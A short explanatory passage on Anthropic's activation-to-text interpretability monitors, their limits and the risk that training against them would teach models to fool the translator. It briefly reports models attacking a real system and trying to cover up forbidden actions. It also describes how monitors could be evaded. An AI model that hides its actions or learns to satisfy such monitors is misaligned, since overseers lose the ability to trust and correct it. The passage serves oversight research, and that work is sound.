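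Auditors have time for this kind of follow-up, but a monitor deciding whether to stop an agent may not. In December 2026, Lindsey reported that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. They are not yet reliable enough to be a main defence. The company also uses them after incidents to find out why a model attacked a real system or tried to cover up something it was not allowed to do.

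It is too early to tell how long the patterns these monitors read will last. An outside commentary, *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, warns that if developers began to reward models for activations that translate into harmless descriptions, the models might learn to satisfy the translator, and the tool would lose much of its value for audits. Anthropic's stated policy rules out training against activation monitors. It also ruled out training against the chain of thought, so the policy will need the kind of check on the reward code that the critics proposed.
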